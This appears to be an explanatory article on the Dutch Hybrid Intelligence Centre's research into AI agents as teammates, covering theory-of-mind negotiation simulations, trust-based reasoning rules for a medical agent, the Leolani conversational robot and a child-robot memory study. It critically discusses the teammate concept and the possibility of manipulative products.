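# AI agents as teammates: the Hybrid Intelligence Centre's collaborative research line

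## What the centre means by an AI teammate

The Hybrid Intelligence Centre is a Dutch research programme on artificial intelligence (AI) that works with people instead of replacing them. The ten-year programme brings together computer scientists, logicians, psychologists, linguists and ethicists from several universities. "Hybrid intelligence", or HI, means combining human and machine intelligence to reach goals that neither could reach alone. One of the centre's four research lines, Collaborative HI, studies agents, which are software systems or robots that perceive, decide and act with some independence. Its researchers want to know what such an agent would need to work as a member of a human team.

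The Dutch state funds the project through a Gravitation grant, which the Dutch Research Council (NWO) awarded at the end of August 2019. The Gravitation scheme supports consortia of leading researchers over long periods. The University of Groningen's *Gravitation Grant for designing Hybrid Intelligence* (2019) gives the amount as nearly 20 million euros, Leiden University's *Gravitation Grant for combining human and artificial intelligence* (2019) gives 19 million, and most later accounts give 20 million. Frank van Harmelen, a computer scientist at VU Amsterdam, led the application. The other founding universities were the University of Amsterdam, TU Delft, Groningen, Leiden and Utrecht. Twente joined as an associate partner in 2021, according to the University of Twente's *Hybrid Intelligence*, so later accounts count seven universities instead of six.

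Twente dates the programme 2019–2029, while Leiden University's *The Hybrid Intelligence Centre* gives 2020–2029. Both are defensible, since TU Delft reported a kick-off meeting on 2 December and the first cohort of researchers started in 2020. Vlek (2024) wrote in *A human should decide*, an article for Groningen's science faculty, that the centre had "recently" received approval for its second five years. As of December 2026, it has about three years left. Van Harmelen's slide deck *Hybrid Intelligence* lists 30 doctoral and postdoctoral researchers in the first cohort, 20 in the second and 25 more for 2025–2028, so many of the results are presumably still to come.

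Collaborative HI is one of the centre's four research lines, whose initials spell CARE. The others are Adaptive HI (systems that learn while people, tasks and surroundings change), Responsible HI (systems that respect legal and ethical limits) and Explainable HI (people and machines that can explain their aims and actions to each other).

### From tools to partners

The programme's founding document is *A Research Agenda for Hybrid Intelligence*, a 2020 article by Akata, Balliet and 24 colleagues. They observe that computers and people are good at different things, and ask how a team could exploit the difference. In *The Quest for Hybrid Intelligence*, an essay from the same year, van Harmelen compared human and machine intelligence to birds and aeroplanes, because both fly but it would not make sense to build one as a substitute for the other.

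Akata and colleagues write about promoting machines "from tools to partners" and describe what machines still need to get there. A machine partner needs a model of the people it deals with, including their skills and typical biases, such as a preference for short-term rewards. It also needs a theory of mind, which is the ability to explain and predict behaviour by attributing beliefs, desires and intentions to others. It must understand joint action well enough to divide tasks and follow a shared plan, and it must handle social norms, especially reciprocity. All of this requires it to read faces, gestures and speech, and to communicate through more than one of these channels.

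The agenda differs from the more familiar idea of a "human in the loop" by calling for reciprocity. In human-in-the-loop machine learning, a person labels examples, corrects outputs or approves decisions, and the system needs no information about the person. Akata and colleagues give this contrast only a sentence, but the surrounding pages supply two reasons for wanting reciprocity. First, research on teams made up entirely of software agents has produced good methods for distributing tasks, but these may fail with people, who react differently to unexpected events and will not always take orders from a program. Second, social science shows that people cooperate largely because others return favours, because reputations matter and because they learn norms from one another. They also judge quickly how much they depend on someone and who holds the power. A machine that takes no account of this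 will get less cooperation from its human partners, however good it is at the task.

The agenda then sets five research questions for Collaborative HI:

1. Which models of negotiation, agreement, planning and delegation suit teams of humans and agents?
2. How can researchers design a computational theory of mind, drawing on social and psychological concepts, for planning collaboration between humans and agents?
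3. How can team members use shared experience to establish common ground, settle uncertainties and conflicts, adjust tasks and goals, and correct actions?
4. What particular difficulties and advantages arise when groups of humans and agents with complementary skills work together?
5. How can a system understand and produce messages that mix speech, expression, gesture and loosely structured information, for the purpose of collaboration?

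These are broad, and Akata and colleagues don't define success for any of them. They are still the fairest standard for judging the research line, because its own researchers chose them before most of the work began.

### Four concepts in one kitchen

Several terms in the agenda come from psychology and linguistics, and their meanings overlap enough to cause confusion. Suppose two friends, Nadia and Tom, are cooking dinner for eight in Nadia's kitchen.

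Nadia knows that her oven runs hot, so she sets it twenty degrees low. She has a *mental model* of the oven, a simplified internal picture that she uses to predict what will happen. She also has a mental model of Tom, whom she expects to work slowly and be careful with a knife.

While Nadia is in the hall, Tom moves the salt from the cupboard to the windowsill. He uses first-order *theory of mind* when he expects her to go to the cupboard because she believes the salt is there. If Nadia saw him move it and he didn't notice, she can use second-order theory of mind to reason that Tom thinks she thinks the salt is in the cupboard, so she understands why he is about to tell her where it is. A zero-order reasoner attributes no mental states to others. It could learn that Nadia usually goes to the cupboard, but it wouldn't understand why, and would have no reason to expect her to act differently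 when she has seen the salt being moved.

A *shared mental model* is the overlap in how team members understand the task and each other, which lets them anticipate one another. If two cooks, Nadia and Tom, both expect Tom to put the fish in last, Nadia can clear a burner at the right moment without either of them having to ask. *Common ground* is what partners in a conversation know and also take each other to know. If Nadia and Tom have each privately noticed that the soup is too salty, their mental models overlap, but neither can rely on the other knowing until one mentions it and the other answers.

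The centre's researchers do not all draw these distinctions in the same way. In Vlek's account of the Groningen work, common ground includes the written and unwritten rules that everyone in a group is aware of, such as those among cyclists at a junction where every direction gets a green light at once. Catholijn Jonker of Delft aims to formalise and measure shared mental models. In *Research Projects & Programmes*, she describes wanting to establish what human and artificial actors should know about each other, quantify how much of that knowledge they share, and build agents that work to increase the sharing.

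### The researchers, and what counts as the centre's work

Rineke Verbrugge, professor of logic and cognition at Groningen and a co-founder of the centre, studies how people reason about other people's thoughts and how to give software a similar ability. At VU Amsterdam, the computational linguist Piek Vossen works on language and conversation, and Koen Hindriks works on social robots, including robots for classrooms and children's hospitals. Dan Balliet, a psychologist who heads the Amsterdam Cooperation Lab there, studies why people cooperate. In Delft, Jonker works on negotiation and teamwork, and Mark Neerincx works on human-centred computing.

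Some of these researchers' best-known results did not come from the centre. The agenda's main evidence that second-order theory of mind helps an agent is a 2013 simulation study by Harmen de Weerd, Verbrugge and Bart Verheij, published six years before the grant. Van Harmelen's slides about the centre also feature it. Jonker lists more than a dozen projects besides Hybrid Intelligence, including a separate Delft laboratory for human-AI teamwork. The sections below mark results that predate the centre or had other funding.

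The agenda is dated in one respect. In 2020, before large language models came into general use, Akata and colleagues wrote that AI surpassed people at many pattern-recognition and optimisation tasks but fell short on general world knowledge, common sense and collaboration. By late 2026 AI agents, alone or in large groups, often finish software projects that would take a skilled person a day or more. The evaluation organisation METR (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*, reported that the best public models complete half of a set of hard, checkable tasks that take skilled people up to 27 hours. The five questions, though, are about working well with a partner, which is a different skill from finishing a long task alone.

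### The quarrel over the word

In a 2025 survey by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consultancy BCG, which Fortune (2026) cites, 76% of executives saw agentic AI more as a coworker than as a tool. Some researchers have opposed calling AI a "teammate" since long before offices adopted such language.

The most persistent critic of the teammate idea is Ben Shneiderman, a computer scientist at the University of Maryland who helped to found the study of human-computer interaction. In 1997 he debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who wanted software agents that take the initiative because they know their users' interests. Shneiderman wanted software that users understand and control, and he still does. Shneiderman (2021) predicted that future technologies would more likely be "supertools and active appliances" than teammates, partners or collaborators. His models are the camera, the Bloomberg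 terminal and the control room for NASA's Mars rovers. Akata and colleagues want human experts in the loop and also ask for reciprocity. Shneiderman, whose own slogan puts humans in the group and computers in the loop, distrusts the phrase "human in the loop" because to him it often suggests a grudging concession by engineers who would rather do without the human.

Shneiderman makes his fullest case against "teammate" in *Hitting the Books*, a book chapter that Engadget excerpted. His complaint is with designers, and he doesn't mind users calling their computer a teammate. He argues that computers are neither legally nor morally accountable, so the people who are accountable must be able to anticipate what the machine will do. He also argues that engineers who picture a teammate tend to copy human abilities and neglect what computers do better. For example, he describes a rescue robot designed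 to send text messages about what its camera picked up, when the operators could have had the video. He cites Victoria Groom and Clifford Nass, who found that calling a robot a teammate raises expectations it cannot meet, and that people react badly when it falls short.

Oren Etzioni, an emeritus professor at the University of Washington, objects more bluntly. He told Communications of the ACM that "partner" anthropomorphises AI, and that with an inhuman partner only the answers matter. This seems too quick, because a correct answer is not much use if it arrives when the surgeon's hands are full or repeats what the surgeon already knows. The purpose of a model of the partner is to help the AI get timing and relevance right.

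A newer criticism, made by Hila (2026) in *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma*, is that writers on hybrid intelligence equivocate between treating AI as a tool-like extension of human plans and as a cognitive agent in its own right. Hila, an information scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, is writing about the field as a whole rather than the Dutch centre, but the criticism fits the 2020 agenda fairly well. Akata and colleagues recommend viewing AI systems as "cognitive prostheses", which are tools, but on the same page they turn to promoting machines from tools to partners. Later, under Responsible HI, they ask whether AI systems are tools or moral entities, and leave the question open.

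*From Augmentation to Symbiosis* (2026), a review of the field, traces the dispute behind this double language to the early 1960s, when J.C.R. Licklider imagined the computer as a colleague and Douglas Engelbart saw it as a means of augmenting people. The agenda's subtitle repeats Engelbart's phrase, "augmenting human intellect", while Collaborative HI is closer to Licklider's view.

This probably matters little for engineering, because "partner" in the agenda comes down to a list of capacities, and a designer can build and test each of them without deciding whether the machine is really an agent. It would matter a great deal for responsibility, but on that subject the centre's researchers sound much like Shneiderman. Verbrugge holds that AI may be very good at reading MRI scans but that a human should still make the final decision in matters of life and death. She told Vlek that preserving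 human norms and values always requires a human. Shneiderman wants no fully autonomous weapons. The two camps also agree more about complementary skills than their vocabulary suggests.

Hila's second point is harder to answer. She argues that researchers should not assume that people's interactions with AI are collaborative, because a company can design a chatbot to foster emotional dependency, which serves the company at the user's expense. The agenda starts from shared goals. It also recommends that agents use what they know about human reciprocity to encourage people to cooperate, but the same knowledge would be just as useful in a manipulative product. The five questions include no safeguard against this, so protection would have to come from the centre's work on Responsible HI.

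Experimental research has not made the word "teammate" more precise. Hughes and Habli (2026), in *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, sorted 53 experimental papers on human-AI teams into five kinds of team. In one study, a person and a face-recognition system checked who might enter a building; in another, two people and an AI flew a reconnaissance mission. *Working with Agentic `Teammates'* (2026) points out that nearly half the literature in that review concerns what Hughes and Habli call an assistant, where one person and one AI take turns and the person always starts. Hughes and Habli suggest distinguishing a team from the use of a tool by whether the members' results depend on each other's actions and whether the team lasts for more than one interaction. By that standard, many "teammates" in published studies are tools, and a finding about one kind of team may not apply to another.

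The remaining disagreement between Shneiderman and the centre is clearest in surgery, which both use as an example. Shneiderman cites the Da Vinci robot, whose instruments the surgeon guides from a console. He considers it an excellent remote-controlled device, not a teammate. The centre works with Dalibor Vasilic, a microsurgeon at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, whose hospital bought a robotic microscope with great enthusiasm in 2020. By 2022 he was complaining, in a conversation that van Harmelen quotes, that he had to adapt to the machine and that it did not know what he was going to do next. Verbrugge would like a camera arm that anticipates the surgeon's next step, or briefly asks whether to look from the other side. It might even notice fatigue and suggest that a colleague take over, although she laughed that no surgeon would listen. Shneiderman's principles point towards better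 controls and a camera that moves only as the surgeon expects. The surgeon stays in charge in both designs, but they differ on whether the camera should have a model of the surgeon's plan. Testing both in an operating theatre would be more informative on that question than debating whether to call the system a teammate.

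## Modelling what a human partner thinks

A camera arm that anticipates a surgeon has to infer what the surgeon wants from their actions. De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij, the Groningen researchers who ran the 2013 simulation study, have often explored this kind of inference using Colored Trails, a board game that other researchers designed to study how people and software make decisions in groups.

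The board has 25 tiles in five colours. Each player starts in the centre with four coloured chips and a goal tile to reach. Moving onto a tile uses up a chip of that tile's colour. Players who lack the right chips can trade. They often need different colours, so a trade can help both of them, but unused chips are also worth points, so each player wants to keep as many as possible.

### Three kinds of negotiator

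De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2015), in *Negotiating with other minds*, had two agents bargain without knowing each other's goals. The agents took turns, and each could accept the last offer, make a counter-offer or walk away.

A zero-order agent learns only from how partners responded to past offers. It groups offers by how many chips go in each direction and counts how often partners accepted each kind. If partners accepted 220 out of 250 offers of two chips for one, it estimates the chance of acceptance at 88% and weighs that against the points it would gain. It lowers its estimates as a partner rejects offers, but it does not recognise that the partner has a goal.

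A first-order agent works out what it would do in the partner's place. If the partner offers a grey chip for a black one, the agent takes each tile that could be the partner's goal and calculates what a player heading there would gain from the trade. It rules out the tiles for which the partner would gain nothing and gives more weight to those for which this would have been a good offer to make. It can then predict how the partner will respond to the agent's offers, including any counter-offer the partner might make.

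A second-order agent allows for a partner who is also drawing conclusions from its offers, so it can use an offer to convey information. In one of the paper's examples, one offer would let the partner rule out five locations for the agent's goal, and another would rule out only two. The agent can also mislead, for instance by exaggerating the value of chips it already holds. It picks the offer it expects to score best.

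No agent can see how its partner reasons, so each one hedges. A first-order agent values a possible offer O like this:

EV(O) = (1 − c₁) · EV₀(O) + c₁ · Σₗ p(l) · EV₁(l, O)

EV(O) is the score the agent expects if it makes offer O. EV₀(O) is the zero-order estimate of that score, based only on past acceptances. EV₁(l, O) is the score the agent predicts by imagining a partner whose goal is tile l, and p(l) is the probability the agent assigns to that goal. Σₗ sums over all possible goals. The weight c₁, between 0 and 1, is the agent's confidence in first-order reasoning.

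In an invented example, the agent values an offer at 100 points from experience. The partner's goal is one tile with probability 0.75, in which case the agent expects 200 points, or another with probability 0.25, in which case it expects none. First-order reasoning therefore gives a value of 150 points. With c₁ at 0.6, the blended value is 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 150 = 130 points.

The agent's confidence in theory of mind rises when the partner's offers resemble those the agent would have made in the partner's position, and falls when they don't. When its confidence is zero, it plays like a zero-order agent. A second-order agent adds another prediction and another confidence weight in the same way. In the simulations, agents tended to lose confidence in theory of mind early in a negotiation, when they knew little about the partner's goal, and to regain it as offers came in.

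### Who gets the larger share

Zero-order agents could trade surprisingly well. At best, a pair gained over 400 points between them in an average of 4.4 turns. But each agent did better by revising its estimates more slowly after a refusal, and when neither revised at all, they repeated the same offers and never agreed. De Weerd and colleagues compare this to the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players who each pursue their own advantage both end up worse off.

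Putting one first-order agent in the pair prevented the breakdown, but the zero-order partner took the larger share. The first-order agent accepted less to reach an agreement, which was still better for it than no deal. Second-order agents did better than first-order partners, and two second-order agents split the gains roughly equally. In such a pair, the degree of stubbornness that was best for each agent was also best for the pair.

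More theory of mind brought stability, but the researchers report that the simulations gave no direct support for their prediction that it would raise the joint score. Second-order reasoning gave no extra benefit against a zero-order partner, and the best joint score of two second-order agents was below that of the best zero-order pair.

In an experiment from the same paper, 27 Groningen students played 24 games against the agents, eight at each order. The students knew that their opponent was a computer player, "Alex", and that they would face different clients, but not that the clients reasoned differently. They had 60 seconds per decision, and a game ended after six offers.

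Students scored 60 points more than the zero-order agents and 50 points less than the first-order agents. Their scores did not differ significantly from those of the second-order agents. This doesn't match the simulations, where the zero-order agent tended to outscore a partner with theory of mind. Perhaps stubbornness is less effective when the game stops after six offers.

To estimate how the students were reasoning, the researchers had a third-order agent watch their offers and rate how closely each student's play resembled that of zero-, first- and second-order agents. The offers resembled first- and second-order play more than zero-order play throughout. They looked significantly more second-order when the opponent was second-order (p < 0.001), while the other two ratings hardly changed. This shift appeared within eight games, whereas earlier experiments had mostly found that people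 reason at low orders in strategic games and adjust slowly.

The measure is limited, though, because the watching agent can only compare a student with its three models, and a student might make an offer that looks second-order for some other reason. It is also unclear how much better the students could have done with a different partner, since none played another person. De Weerd, Broers and Verbrugge (2015), in *Savvy software agents can encourage the use of second-order theory of mind*, a shorter report of the same experiment, add that every student could have scored more without lowering the agent's score. Results against second-order agents generally came closest to that limit, so the researchers suggest using such agents to train negotiators.

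### When the board keeps changing

Seven years later, the Groningen group asked when theory of mind is worth the effort. In *Higher-order theory of mind is especially useful in unpredictable negotiations*, De Weerd, Verbrugge and Verheij (2022) used a three-player version of the game in which the players know each other's goals. An "allocator" and a "competitor" simultaneously make one offer each to a "responder", who accepts the better offer or neither. Reaching the goal earns 50 points, each tile short of it subtracts 10, and each unused chip adds 5.

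In the paper's first example, the allocator can take only one step with its own chips and would finish three tiles short with three chips left, for a score of −15. The responder would finish two tiles short with three chips left, for −5. The allocator proposes swapping all their chips. It would then reach its goal and score 50, and the responder would reach hers with one chip left and score 55. The competitor offers her two black chips for a white and a purple one, which would give the competitor 55 and the responder 50. The allocator's offer would raise her score by 60 points and the competitor's by 55, so she accepts the allocator's.

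Because the goals are visible, the formula for this version does not sum over possible goals. The allocator has to guess the rival's offer instead. If it correctly predicts an offer worth 55 points to the responder, it can work out that an offer worth 60 will win, one worth 55 will win half the time, and anything lower will lose. A zero-order allocator can use only its record of past acceptances.

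Each simulated trio played 1,000 practice games and then one that counted, and the researchers averaged the results over 5,000 runs. When the board, chips and goals never changed, a zero-order allocator facing a zero-order competitor gained 14.8 points by negotiating, and a first-order allocator gained 16.8. When all three changed in each game, the zero-order allocator gained 0 points and the first-order allocator gained 22.0. Second- and third-order reasoning helped further against competitors that used theory of mind, but fourth-order reasoning gave no significant further benefit.

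The 2022 zero-order agent gained nothing because it kept separate records for every combination of board, chips and goal. With 5²⁵ possible boards, about 300 quadrillion, it practically never met the same situation twice, so it held on to its starting assumption that any offer would succeed and asked for all the responder's chips. The zero-order agent of 2015 also faced a new board every game, but it could generalise by counting chips, and it traded quite well. The 22-point gap is therefore probably due as much to the 2022 agent's limited ability to learn as to the power of theory of mind. It is still believable that theory of mind helps, since a model of what others want, unlike a list of past outcomes, carries over to new situations.

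De Weerd and colleagues note in their discussion that higher-order theory of mind usually helps less in cooperative settings than in competitive ones, which may matter more to the centre than the scores. They suggest this is because partners try to be predictable, while competitors try to be unpredictable. An agent may therefore need a less elaborate model of a good human teammate's thinking than of a rival's. An earlier personal grant to Verbrugge from the research council's Vici scheme, not the centre's money, funded both the 2015 and 2022 papers.

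### Trust as a shortcut

A partner in Colored Trails has at most one unknown goal, but a doctor has an open-ended number of beliefs about patients, tests and colleagues, and an agent that tried to track them all would soon have too many to maintain. The centre funded a different approach, by Emre Erdogan at Utrecht with Frank Dignum, Verbrugge and Pınar Yolum. *TOMA* (Erdogan, Dignum and colleagues, 2025) proposes that an agent should condense its beliefs into a few summaries of the kind people use, such as trust, and use those to decide. The paper calls these summaries "abstractions", and ToMA is short for theory of mind with abstractions.

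The method uses epistemic logic, a formal language for statements about who knows or believes what. Statements can be nested, as in "the agent believes that the doctor believes that the agent is competent". In this logic, whatever an agent knows is true, but its beliefs may be false. Rules written in advance turn these statements into summaries, and further rules turn the summaries into actions.

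The main example is a software "agent doctor" that analyses test results while a human doctor interviews and examines the patient. They disagree about the diagnosis. The agent knows that its colleague is a doctor and that they are working together in a medical setting, and it concludes that it trusts her because it has a rule that these two facts justify trust. It doesn't assume that she trusts it on the same grounds, because she may also want an agent that communicates well and has medical skill. It therefore has to believe that she believes it has these qualities before it can conclude that she trusts it. If it later sees her make critical mistakes, another rule withdraws its trust.

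The agent can also act to change what its human partner thinks. If it infers that she distrusts it because she doesn't know what it can do, it demonstrates its abilities. In another case, a patient lies to his doctor. The agent infers that he doesn't trust her, but it believes she thinks he does. It warns her about this mismatch and about relying on the interview, and advises bringing in another doctor.

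Erdogan, Verbrugge and Yolum (2024), in *Computational Theory of Mind with Abstractions for Effective Human-Agent Collaboration*, reduce the diagnostic dispute to four cases:

| Who trusts whom | What the agent does |
|---|---|
| Each trusts the other | Talks it through with the doctor |
| Only the agent trusts | Agrees with the doctor |
| Only the doctor trusts | Persuades the doctor |
| Neither trusts | Advises consulting another doctor |

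It is easy to follow why such an agent did what it did, which is an advantage over a system that learned its behaviour from data. But some of the rules look unwise. An agent that gives way because it trusts the doctor withholds the independent judgement that made it useful. In one worked case, it accepts her diagnosis even though its own test results conflict with it and it knows the patient distrusts her. Erdogan and colleagues mention gentler options, such as asking her for more information first or accepting while explaining why. The rule to persuade a doctor who trusts the agent is also worrying, because she is less likely to check what it tells her.

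The 2025 paper works through these cases by logic alone. The simulations in the 2024 paper dealt with upkeep, or how often an agent should revise its summaries. Erdogan and colleagues scored each strategy by dividing the number of up-to-date summaries the agent used in discussions by the number of updates it made. The best strategy was to update only just before a discussion, and only if a relevant belief had changed. Truthful communication, especially when comprehensive, helped the agent keep an accurate picture of the other's trust. The paper gives these results without figures. *Effective Maintenance of Computational Theory of Mind for Human-AI Collaboration* (Erdogan, Dignum and Verbrugge, 2024) also studied upkeep with simulated agents in a medical scenario.

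### Four agents and a group photo

In *Mitigating Privacy Conflicts with Computational Theory of Mind*, Erdogan, Aydın and colleagues (2025) simulated four agents deciding whether to put a group picture online. Each agent bids for or against, and the side with the larger total wins. The researchers took the agents' strategies from an earlier experiment in which 40 people each played 16 rounds of a similar game. Those people mostly stuck to their own preferences. When they changed their vote after seeing the others' choices, they usually switched from sharing to not sharing (36 of 52 cases).

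One agent varied from test to test, and the other three followed a fixed bidding rule. The researchers counted a violation when the group shared a picture against the varying agent's wishes, and another when it did so against those of at least one of the others. These are the averages over ten runs of 1,000 rounds:

| Strategy of the varying agent | Its own violations | Others' violations | Total |
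|---|---|---|---|
| No theory of mind | 190.1 | 364.9 | 555.0 |
| Follows the expected majority | 249.4 | 375.6 | 625.0 |
| Pushes its own preference, with learning | 105.9 | 375.0 | 480.9 |
| Protects everyone's privacy, with learning | 110.3 | 225.0 | 335.3 |

The best agent cut violations by about 40%. It bid high to keep a picture private when it expected the majority to share, and gave up its own wish to share when it expected the others to object. The agent that followed the majority did worse than one with no theory of mind. The agent that pushed its own preference protected itself very well but did nothing for the others. Predicting what others wanted helped them only when the agent's strategy was to protect them. This fits the earlier concern that a manipulative product could use the same knowledge.

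How much theory of mind these agents use is also debatable. Without learning, they assume that everyone shares their own preferences, while with learning they keep a running estimate of how often others vote to share each kind of picture. This estimate is close to what the Groningen papers would call zero-order reasoning, since it tracks how people vote without modelling why.

The 40 people helped to shape the agents but never interacted with them. The healthcare examples involved no human participants. Utrecht awarded Erdogan's doctorate in May 2026 for the thesis *Computational Theory of Mind for Effective Hybrid Intelligence*, whose abstract describes only simulations and illustrative scenarios. It is therefore still unknown whether a real doctor would find such an agent helpful. The 2015 student experiment tested people against agents with theory of mind, but the task was bargaining and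 the agents did not use ToMA.

### Does the agent need a model of minds at all?

Van der Meulen, Verbrugge and van Duijn (2025) warn AI researchers, themselves included, against four misconceptions: that AI needs a theory-of-mind module because people have one, that every social interaction requires advanced theory of mind, that all theory of mind is the same, and that current systems already have it.

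The work above gives some support to the first three warnings. First-order reasoning was worth two points on an unchanging board. The Groningen and Utrecht agents share a label but do rather different things. A module may not be needed, since van der Meulen and colleagues point to a model trained on human play that matched agents with theory of mind without explicitly modelling anyone's mind. If that result holds more widely, the case for explicit models would depend more on being able to inspect them, as one can with ToMA's rules, than on their performance.

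The fourth warning is mainly about large language models. In a 2025 review, Erdogan and colleagues describe how these models at first seemed to pass the standard tests for children, which work like the example of Tom moving the salt. Accuracy dropped when researchers changed the stories, and was lower still on second-order questions. But those models dated from 2023 or earlier, so their failures are weak evidence of what the models of late 2026 can do.

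Newer tests use conversations in which each language-model agent holds private information and has to decide what to ask for and what to reveal. Prompting the models to reason about what the others know has reduced privacy leaks and improved coordination, which suggests that making this reasoning explicit still helps. But the models often failed to seek out information they needed. Erdogan and colleagues propose using ToMA's rules to keep track of what the human partner thinks and a language model to handle the conversation.

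## Building shared understanding through conversation

ToMA's rules work on beliefs already written in logic, but a robot in a care home has to form its beliefs from what it sees and what people tell it, and people make mistakes and disagree. *Leolani* (Vossen, Baez and colleagues, 2018) describes a robot that stores what people tell it along with who said it. Leolani runs on Pepper, a humanoid robot. Piek Vossen's group at VU Amsterdam built it before the centre existed, with funding from the university and Vossen's Spinoza grant from the Dutch Research Council.

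### From a sentence to a claim

Leolani's memory is a knowledge graph, which stores facts as linked statements, each with a subject, a relation and an object. Suppose Lenka tells the robot, "I am from Serbia." Speech recognition turns the sound into text, and face recognition identifies Lenka. Hand-written rules then find the parts of the sentence, replace "I" with the speaker, and produce a statement linking Lenka to Serbia. The software also checks the sentence for negation, certainty and emotion.

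It attaches these to a record of the utterance, which names the speaker and points to the claim. Any number of people can therefore take a position on the same claim. In one of the paper's examples, the claim is that Bram is laughing. Lenka says he is, but she is uncertain. Selene denies it, and Lenka then agrees with Selene. Leolani stores one claim and three positions on it:

| Source | Position | Certainty |
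|---|---|---|
| Lenka, at first | Confirms | Uncertain |
| Selene | Denies | Certain |
| Lenka, later | Denies | Certain |

Because the robot keeps the earlier record, it can work out that Lenka changed her mind. The robot can also use a camera as a source. If software reads Bram's expression as sad, the robot can store that as its own view beside the other two.

Vossen and colleagues call this a theory of mind because Leolani allows for people having beliefs that are false or differ from its own. It is more limited than the Groningen negotiators' theory of mind, since Leolani records what people said but does not predict what they will do or represent nested beliefs.

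### Questions from gaps and conflicts

After each new statement, Leolani searches its graph for something worth talking about, such as a missing fact, a conflict or a doubt. When it meets Selene, it finds no place of origin for her, so it asks where she is from. She says Mexico. It finds no other friends from Mexico and tells her that it now knows one person from there.

In another example, Lenka tells Leolani that Bram likes romantic films, then leaves. Bram comes in and says he likes science fiction. Leolani looks up what Bram likes and finds two answers. It says it is surprised and reports who said what, which gives Bram a chance to clear things up. The two statements are compatible, though, because plenty of people like both genres. Leolani found a conflict only because its software was built for a single answer. To avoid this, its designers would have to decide, for each relation, whether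 one answer rules out another.

Its test for trust is also crude, because a confident lie would pass. When Bram asks whether it believes Lenka about Serbia, it checks her statement for any doubt or denial, finds none, and says it believes her.

Later papers developed the robot's search for questions to ask. *Evaluating Agent Interactions Through Episodic Knowledge Graphs* (Báez Santamaría, Vossen and Baier, 2022) calls the searches "thoughts" and ties each to a "drive", such as making the robot's knowledge more complete or getting on better with the speaker. If someone says they like reading and the robot doesn't know the word, it asks whether reading is something people do.

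The agent must still choose among many possible questions. In *Knowledge acquisition for dialogue agents using reinforcement learning on graph representations*, Baez Santamaria, Wang and Vossen (2024) had an agent learn to choose by trial and error. It can pick from eight kinds of pattern in its graph, including gaps and conflicts. It measures the graph before and after the reply, and the difference determines its reward, so nobody has to rate the conversation. An agent trained for more complete knowledge counts claims, while one trained for more diverse knowledge counts people's perspectives on them.

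Baez Santamaria and colleagues call this a proof of concept, and they set aside the problems of understanding and producing language. The choice of measure also matters, because if an agent only counts claims, learning that someone owns a pen counts as much as learning that she is allergic to penicillin.

### Recording a conversation and scoring it

To study why such conversations succeed or fail, researchers need a record of what the robot saw and heard and how it interpreted it. *EMISSOR* (Báez Santamaría, Baier and colleagues, 2021), which the centre partly funded, presents a platform for creating such records. In its example, a man called Carl tells the robot, Leolani, that he cannot find his pillbox. Leolani sees it under the table and tells him, and he confirms that he has found it.

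EMISSOR stores the images, sound and text as parallel streams on one timeline and divides each stream into segments. One segment might be the part of an image that shows the pillbox, and another the words Carl uses to mention it. Both link to the same entry in the knowledge graph, so a researcher can trace a claim back to the picture or sentence behind it. The graph can also hold two views of the same moment, such as when the robot Leolani knows where the pillbox is and Carl does not. Leolani can then tell him, and once he confirms, the location becomes part of their common ground.

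The example has only three utterances, and the 2021 version of EMISSOR aligned events in time but not yet in space. *A modular architecture for creating multimodal agents* (2022) extends the idea to a platform where researchers can build different agents and compare their conversations in the same format.

In the 2022 evaluation paper, which the centre also helped to fund, Báez Santamaría and colleagues tried to score conversations by the graphs they produce. Of their nine sets of dialogue, six were between students and Leolani, two were between chatbots, and one combined the exchanges between Monica and Chandler in the sitcom *Friends*. The students gave Leolani's responses an average overall score of 2.73 out of 5, rating them fairly understandable (3.41) but not very interesting (2.28).

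Sparseness, meaning how loosely connected the graph is, was the graph measure that correlated best with the students' overall rating. The correlation was 0.194, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. For USR, an existing automatic score, it was 0.088. The researchers conclude that their method agrees better with human judgement. This is true of the overall rating, but 0.194 is still far too weak to replace human raters. They also chose the best of many measures using only six rated conversations, which probably inflates the correlation. The direction of the relationship is unclear too, because the correlation is positive but they write in their discussion that ratings rise as sparseness falls.

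The graphs were more useful for diagnosing what went wrong. Leolani and the chatbot Blenderbot talked for 298 turns and produced only six claims, largely because Blenderbot kept repeating that it had a dog. This repetition showed up as a steep rise in the ratio of mentions to claims. One student conversation produced 27 claims in 83 turns, but the researchers had told the students which kinds of sentence the robot could process. A low score may also reflect limits in the software that extracts the claims. Monica and Chandler, for instance, scored zero for perspectives because the extractor for their dialogue could not detect any.

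### Why people kept using long descriptions

People who talk about the same thing repeatedly tend to shorten what they call it. Jaap Kruijt, a computational linguist in Vossen's group, wanted to know whether this also happens when they talk with a robot. VU Amsterdam's *Robots and Humans Communicate Better by Learning from Each Other’s Language Use* (2025) describes the game he used, which is like "Guess Who?" and has a participant and a robot talk about the people in their pictures. Kruijt tracked whether the descriptions became shorter and more personal as the game went on. He also built a model that let him control how the robot interpreted the descriptions.

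The participants and the robot understood each other better over time, but the participants mostly kept using detailed descriptions. People quickly develop nicknames and other short references with each other, but Kruijt saw much less of this with the robot. He thinks context is the main reason. When a short description could fit more than one person, speakers add detail to avoid confusion, and people are better than robots at noticing when this is necessary.

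Long descriptions may therefore be a sensible precaution with a partner that might not understand a nickname, but they take more time, which would matter more in an operating theatre than in a game. VU Amsterdam does not report the number of participants or the size of the improvement, so it is hard to say how much the robot achieved.

### A robot that remembers the panda

Koen Hindriks studies longer relationships between people and social robots. *Memory-Based Personalization for Fostering a Long-Term Child-Robot Relationship* (Ligthart, Neerincx and Hindriks, 2022) tests whether a robot that remembers what children told it keeps their interest after the novelty has worn off. The paper lists no funder.

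Forty-six Dutch schoolchildren, nearly all aged eight to ten, each had five conversations of about 15 minutes with a robot called Hero over two months. Three professional writers helped create the dialogue, which followed Hero's progress through the Robot Olympics. From the second session on, Hero used its memory with 24 of the children. It greeted them by name and with a secret handshake they had invented together, and it returned to subjects they liked. A child who had wanted a panda as a pet might hear more about pandas the following week. The other 22 children got a wave and generic remarks of the same length. Two of these 22 dropped out, leaving 44 children for the analysis.

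| Measure | With memory | Without memory | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to continue, last session (median, out of 5) | 4.8 | 4.3 | Yes |
| Closeness to the robot, last session (mean, out of 5) | 3.95 | 3.41 | Yes |
| Continuity between sessions (median, out of 5) | 4.75 | 3.50 | Yes |
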